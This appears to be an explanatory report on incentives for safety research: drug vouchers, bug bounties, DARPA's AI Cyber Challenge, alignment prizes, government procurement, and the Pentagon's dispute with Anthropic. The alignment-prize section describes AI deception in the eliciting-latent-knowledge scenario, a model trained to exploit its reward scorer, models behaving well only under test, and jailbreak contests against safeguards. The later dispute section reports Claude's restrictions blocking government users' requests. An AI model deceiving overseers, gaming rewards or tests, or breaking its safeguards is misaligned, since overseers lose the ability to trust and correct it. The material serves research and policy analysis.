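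The guarantee rewarded innovation and supply in general. A vaccine had to be safe to qualify, but a company earned nothing extra for making it safer than required or studying its rare side effects.

### Vouchers for faster review

Since 2007 the US has also rewarded companies that develop drugs for neglected tropical diseases. It later added rare childhood diseases and threats such as smallpox. The company gets a voucher that cuts the FDA's target time for reviewing another drug from ten months to six. It can use the voucher for a profitable drug of its own or sell it.

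GAO's *Drug Development* (2020), a review by Congress's audit office, counted 31 vouchers by September 2019. Companies had sold 17 of them, for about $67 million to $350 million each. The few studies it found detected little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies GAO interviewed said the vouchers had influenced them, but only one called them pivotal, and companies that profit from the programme have a reason to praise it.

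A voucher's price doesn't depend on the cost or importance of the work that earned it, and it falls as more vouchers come on the market. The most recent sales listed in Lowenstein Sandler's *Congress Reauthorizes Pediatric Priority Review Voucher Program in FY2026 Budget* (2026) were for $150 million to $200 million. Tropical disease vouchers have also gone to drugs that weren't new. In 2014 Knight Therapeutics received one for miltefosine, which doctors in India had used for more than a decade to treat the parasitic disease leishmaniasis. Knight sold the voucher for $125 million.

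Congress likes vouchers because they require no budget spending. In February 2026 it renewed the programme for rare childhood diseases until September 2029. The programme had already awarded 63 vouchers (Fierce Pharma, *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*, 2026). Like the vaccine guarantee, vouchers reward new products but not research on the dangers of existing ones. Each voucher also leaves the FDA four fewer months to look for problems in another drug.

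### Payments for software flaws

Many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, a practice known as a bug bounty. In 2013 Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner examined about three years of payments for flaws in two web browsers. Google had paid roughly $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox. The rewarded flaws made up 28 percent of all those fixed in Chrome over the period and 24 percent of those fixed in Firefox.

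Each programme cost about as much as one full-time security researcher, who would have been unlikely to find as many flaws alone. Thomas Walshe and Andrew Simpson similarly found in 2020 that bounties at a broader set of companies cost less per year on average than two extra software engineers. But the companies' own staff and people who reported flaws without receiving a bounty still found most of the browser flaws, so bounties are useful alongside a security team but a poor replacement for it.

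Bounties work well because a company can easily check a reported flaw by trying the attack the finder describes. Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng estimated in 2021 that raising payments by 10 percent brought in only 1 to 2 percent more reports. At that rate, doubling payments would bring in about 7 to 15 percent more. Many hackers seem to care about reputation and learning as well as money.

AI has made this checking more time-consuming. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used on a huge number of devices, had paid more than $90,000 for reports of about 80 genuine flaws since 2019. In 2025 they received a flood of reports, many of them plausible nonsense written by AI, and only about 5 percent described a real flaw. They stopped paying at the end of January 2026. When anyone can produce a report in seconds, a reward also attracts people who hope to get lucky, and the payer has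 to read everything they send.

Most bug bounty hunting is testing, because a report typically concerns one mistake in one product. Hunters who discover a new type of flaw are doing security research, but the bounty usually pays only for the instance they reported.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to August 2025, asking teams to build systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The prize money totalled $29.5 million. Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, seven semifinalists won $2 million each, and the top three teams in the final shared $8.5 million. The winner, Team Atlanta, included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung.

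DARPA solved the problem of checking by planting flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. The judges knew where the flaws were and could test whether a proposed fix removed the flaw without breaking the program. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. They fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced fixes for 11.

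The average task in the final cost about $152 to run. Dividing the prize money by the 18 real flaws gives $1.6 million per flaw, more than a thousand times what Google paid in the Chrome programme. The contest was a very expensive way to buy bug reports, but the teams released their systems as free software, so anyone can keep using and improving them.

This was plainly security research, and probably the clearest success among the prizes here. Some of the improvement would have happened without a contest, because the AI models the teams built on got much better between the two rounds. Part of the money wasn't a pull incentive, since the small companies received theirs before they had built anything.

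### Prizes for AI alignment

Prizes for alignment research have been small so far. The table includes two grant programmes for comparison.

| Competition | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round, 2017–2018 | $15,000 paid | Essays, mostly on theory |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022 | Up to $50,000 per proposal | 197 proposals, of which 56 shared $274,000; none won the top amount |
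| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | $250,000 offered | 11 winners of $5,000 each; nobody won a larger prize |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | $250,000 paid | Eight new sets of safety tests |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, from 2023 | $10 million offered | Grants to outside researchers |
| UK Alignment Project, from 2025 | About £27 million | Grants to 60 projects in the first round |

The four prizes paid out less than $600,000 in total. Anthropic spends that much on compute for safety research in about three hours, by the rough estimate of $438 million a quarter. So their failure to solve alignment is almost no evidence about what a large prize could do.

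A much larger prize illustrates the risk that a funder will be unable to pay. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views about the future of AI. FTX went bankrupt two months later, and the fund's staff resigned. A company that had spent millions trying to win a prize from such a fund would have been unable to collect it.

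The Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge shows how hard it is to specify a solution. The nonprofit asked contestants to imagine an AI that guards a diamond and can predict what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may know the diamond is gone, but if people train it by rewarding answers that look right to them, it could learn to say the diamond is safe. Contestants had to propose a training method that would make the AI report what it knows.

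Nobody could test the proposals on an AI that knew much more than its trainers, so the judges tried to think of a case in which each method would fail. They rewarded proposals that forced them to find a new kind of failure. This was a sensible way to buy ideas, but it depended on the judges' imagination. A $1 billion prize that depended on whether a few people could think of an objection would invite disputes.

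Behavioural tests have other weaknesses. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a judge needs about three million trials with no failures, and the trials have to resemble real use. A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave well only during tests. A method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

The Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded tasks on which larger models did worse, because such tasks could warn of problems in future models. On several winning tasks, even larger models then did better again. If a prize depends on a fixed set of tests, contestants can train models to pass them. They can also win by building a more capable model, since scores on many safety tests closely track general ability.

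But a prize could target the parts of alignment that can be tested. Planted faults work for AI models much as they did for DARPA. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed. A prize could use dozens of such models, with one group paid to hide the faults and another to find them.

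Attacks on safeguards are even easier to judge. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get a protected model to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got it to answer all eight, and the company paid out $55,000. The security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest that year with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

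These contests mostly reward people for finding failures, which is closer to testing than to research. A prize for prevention could pay a safeguard's developer for every month that it withstands attempts to break it. When a contest uses planted faults, they may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally in training, so a winning method could still miss the faults that matter most.

The children's drug programme shows another way to avoid the problem of checking, because the FDA rewards companies for completing a study, not for finding a cure. A government could similarly write a detailed request for a safety study, for example of whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. It could pay the developer a fixed amount for any complete and honest answer, including an alarming one. Judges would only have to decide whether the developer had done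 the study properly.

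## Government purchasing as a lever on safety

Governments buy cars, software and AI models for their own use, and they can refuse any that don't meet a safety requirement. This can cost less than a prize, because the government would have bought something anyway. It binds fewer companies than a law does, since a company that dislikes the terms can give up the sale.

Whether a company does the safety research required for government orders depends partly on whether it expects officials to enforce the requirement. Suppose the research costs $20 million, and the orders would bring in $30 million of profit before that cost. If the company is sure of enforcement, it does the research and keeps $10 million. If it sees an even chance that officials will waive the requirement, its expected profit without the research is $15 million, so it skips the research.

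### The order for cars with airbags

American carmakers had the technology for airbags long before they sold many. In the mid-1970s they put airbags in only about 10,000 cars, according to an American Prospect article co-written by the advocate who persuaded the government to buy some. In the early 1980s that advocate convinced the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys cars for federal agencies, to request driver's-side airbags. General Motors opposed the idea, and only Ford bid.

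The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, paid the extra cost of the air bags. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) put that cost at about $1,050 a car, or $5.25 million for the 5,000 Ford Tempos in the main order. The Defense Department took another 300. In 1987 the GSA ordered 1,500 more cars for $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987).

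At the handover of the Ford airbag cars, Transportation Secretary Dole said she hoped the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to everyone (Dole, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, 1985). Ford did make them an option on the Tempo and the similar Topaz, and several insurance companies bought cars with airbags for their employees. By July 1988, Chrysler was fitting driver's airbags as standard on six of its lines (Automotive Fleet, *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags*, 1988). The three big American carmakers sold a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990.

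The airbags worked well. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 167 crashes in which airbags deployed, including some in police cars fitted with them under a related project. Nobody in those crashes had a severe or critical injury. But GAO had warned that the projects were too small to measure how many injuries airbags prevented. The projects were more useful for finding out whether carmakers could produce airbags, whether the equipment was reliable and whether drivers would accept it.

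The order probably brought Ford's airbag to market sooner, but it wasn't the only cause of the change. In July 1984, before the first cars arrived, the government had also required carmakers to phase in automatic protection, either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. The rule covered 10 percent of 1987 models and all 1990 models. Many drivers disliked the automatic belts, which gave carmakers another reason to choose airbags.

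The order also paid for little new research. Ford's technical paper, *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, describes how engineers adapted parts from a 1981 experimental programme for a smaller car.

### The Orange Book

The US Defense Department wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer without seeing each other's secrets. In 1983 a new centre at the National Security Agency published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating the security of commercial products.

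The ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system let users control who could read their files and recorded what users did. A system rated B1 or higher had to stop secret information from reaching someone without clearance, even if a user tried to share it. An A1 system also needed a mathematical proof that its design matched a formal model of security.

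The centre's staff expected companies to start at C2 and move up to higher levels. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Of 76 evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, 15 were at those levels, and several of those were repeat evaluations of the same product.

Highly rated systems didn't make money. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version of its A1 system and never broke even. Digital Equipment started planning a high-security system in 1981 but didn't begin full field tests until late 1989, when the computer it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. Lipner, the manager responsible for the system, cancelled it in 1990 because too few customers wanted it.

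Certification was slow and unpredictable. Evaluators demanded detailed design documents even for C2 and B1 systems, though the Orange Book required little documentation at those levels. An entry in the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". One company's A1 product spent five years in evaluation. Agencies would also ask for strong security in a request for bids and then relax the requirement.

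A firmer rule for the lower rating, C2, had more effect. In 1987 the government told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most big vendors then had their standard operating systems evaluated, though evaluations peaked in 1994 and 1995, after the deadline. The features that C2 required are now common, but Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. In the late 1990s, when independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial products, evaluated products did no better under attack than others.

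The Orange Book generated security research, but much of it was on the wrong problems. Lipner thinks it led researchers and companies into "blind alleys", including formal models of a kind of access control that few customers used. A buyer who specifies the solution too closely can prompt a lot of research that does little to improve safety.

### Why the airbag order did better

| | Airbag order | Orange Book, B2 and above |
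|---|---|---|
| Volume | 5,300 cars in the first round | No promised sales |
| Delay | Two to three years from decision to delivery | Eight years from plan to full field test at Digital |
| Certification | Ford's own tests, which the regulator checked against existing standards | Long reviews by government evaluators, with documents at the company's expense |
| Enforcement | Ford had to deliver airbags to fulfil the contract | Agencies often relaxed the requirement |

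The airbag order succeeded even though the first 5,300 cars were only about 0.05 percent of the roughly 11 million that Americans bought in 1985. Ford knew how many it would sell, and the government covered the extra cost, whereas the makers of high-security computers had to guess whether anyone would buy their machines.

Private demand also mattered. An airbag protects any driver, so a car built for the government could also appeal to an insurance company or a family. But banks cared more about preventing unauthorized changes to their data than about keeping users with different clearances apart, so the expensive parts of an A1 system had little value to them.

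Even a large buyer can't always get suppliers to accept its terms. Automotive Fleet reported that, in an earlier dispute, Senator Abraham Ribicoff suspected Ford, General Motors and Chrysler of quietly boycotting government sales over extra safety requirements.

### Cloud services, defence contractors and secure software

Since 2011 the US government has run FedRAMP to approve the security of cloud services before agencies use them. Congress's audit office found in 2019 that 15 of 24 large agencies didn't always use it. In a later review, some providers estimated that approval cost between $300,000 and $3.7 million. Microsoft can easily afford that, but it is a serious obstacle for a small company.

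Approval doesn't guarantee good security, and a threat not to buy is weak once the buyer can't easily do without the product. In 2023 Chinese hackers stole emails from the State and Commerce departments through Microsoft's cloud, and a federal review board called the company's security culture inadequate. ProPublica reported in 2026 that FedRAMP's reviewers had approved another Microsoft service without getting the security documents they wanted, partly because agencies already relied on it.

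Defence contractors that handle sensitive information have had to meet 110 security requirements since the end of 2017, but for years most reported their own compliance. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, 87 percent scored below 70 on a scale where 110 means full compliance. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104, but an outside consultant later put it at −142. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a government lawsuit.

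The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification to replace many of these self-reports with outside checks. It began to appear in contracts in November 2025, about six years after the Pentagon announced it, and the Pentagon planned to use outside certification much more widely from November 2026. The Pentagon expected more than 75,000 companies to need an outside certificate eventually, but by late 2025 fewer than 1,000 had one.

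The rule on secure software lasted even less time. In 2021, after Russian hackers entered federal networks through an update to SolarWinds software, President Biden ordered agencies to buy only from companies that followed secure development practices. Companies had to sign a form saying they did, with the first deadline in June 2024. In January 2025 Biden ordered them to supply evidence as well, but President Trump dropped that requirement that June. In January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring the form across all agencies and let each agency decide what to ask for.

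There appear to be no public figures on whether the forms reduced security flaws. The first deadline came three years after the original order, and the general requirement ended less than two years later. A company that began a two-year research project to meet the requirement might have finished too late to benefit.

All three programmes mostly require day-to-day security and compliance, so a company can pass without doing any security research.

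### Public purchasing and private research

Economists have found that government purchases can increase private R&D. Frank Lichtenberg (1988) studied American companies during the military build-up of the early 1980s. He estimated that each dollar of contracts awarded through design and technical competition led companies to spend another 54 cents of their own on R&D, while contracts awarded without such competition tended to reduce companies' own R&D spending. Companies were probably investing to win the next contract, much as they would to win a prize.

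Viktor Slavtchev and Simon Wiederhold (2016) compared US states and found that private R&D rose when federal purchases shifted towards high-tech products. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence spending to separate cause from effect, and found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded R&D raised private R&D by about 5 to 6 percent.

None of these studies measured safety research. A government that buys the fastest aircraft or the most capable AI model rewards capability research, so more purchasing could lower the share of research that goes to safety. To encourage safety research, the buyer has to make safety a condition of winning the contract.

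### What governments ask of AI suppliers

US, British and EU purchasing rules for AI deal mainly with how agencies use it. An April 2025 White House memo gave US agencies a year to start testing "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, before using it. Agencies also have to assess its likely effects and monitor it. Under a December 2025 memo, they may buy only language models designed to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and must get basic documentation from the supplier.

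In the UK, official guidance encourages departments to consider an AI system's risks before they buy it and lets them ask bidders to disclose their use of AI. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has written model contract clauses for AI. The version for high-risk systems covers risk management, data quality and human oversight, but public bodies don't have to use it. Neither the UK guidance nor the model clauses set a minimum amount of safety research.

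The largest developers get little of their revenue directly from government. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. The full amount would have averaged $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1, which suggests they wanted government customers for reasons other than immediate income.

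That 0.15 percent is still a larger share than Ford's airbag order was of the American car market. But the GSA wanted something that Ford knew how to build and other customers might buy. If a government asked for proof that a frontier model won't deceive its users, nobody could yet supply it, as with the highest Orange Book ratings. Writing a specific safety study into the contract would be more realistic.

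### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A buyer can also pressure a supplier to remove safety restrictions. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Axios reported in February that the Pentagon was considering labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the language, and it refused on February 26.

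Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes but said its contract contained similar limits.

In early March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed from the department's systems within 180 days. It argued mainly that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful military tasks its product will do. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the company and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether the contract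 allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. Hegseth warned that a model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

That is partly a safety argument, since soldiers can die when equipment stops working. The Pentagon wanted a model that reliably follows its user's instructions, which is one aim of alignment research. Anthropic's restrictions were meant mainly to protect other people, such as civilians and Americans under surveillance. A government, like a business customer, has more reason to pay for safety that protects itself than for safety that protects others.

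Two courts, applying different laws, have reached different conclusions. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one version of the label as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that military contractors stop doing business with it. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

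On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate label under a 2018 supply-chain law. The majority found that the Pentagon had good reason to see a security risk and had acted because of the contract terms, not Anthropic's views on AI regulation.

The label could cost Anthropic far more than the contract. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Other developers may now hesitate to restrict how the military uses their models, and they have less reason to fund research on restrictions they expect to remove.

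On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse predicted that day that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).
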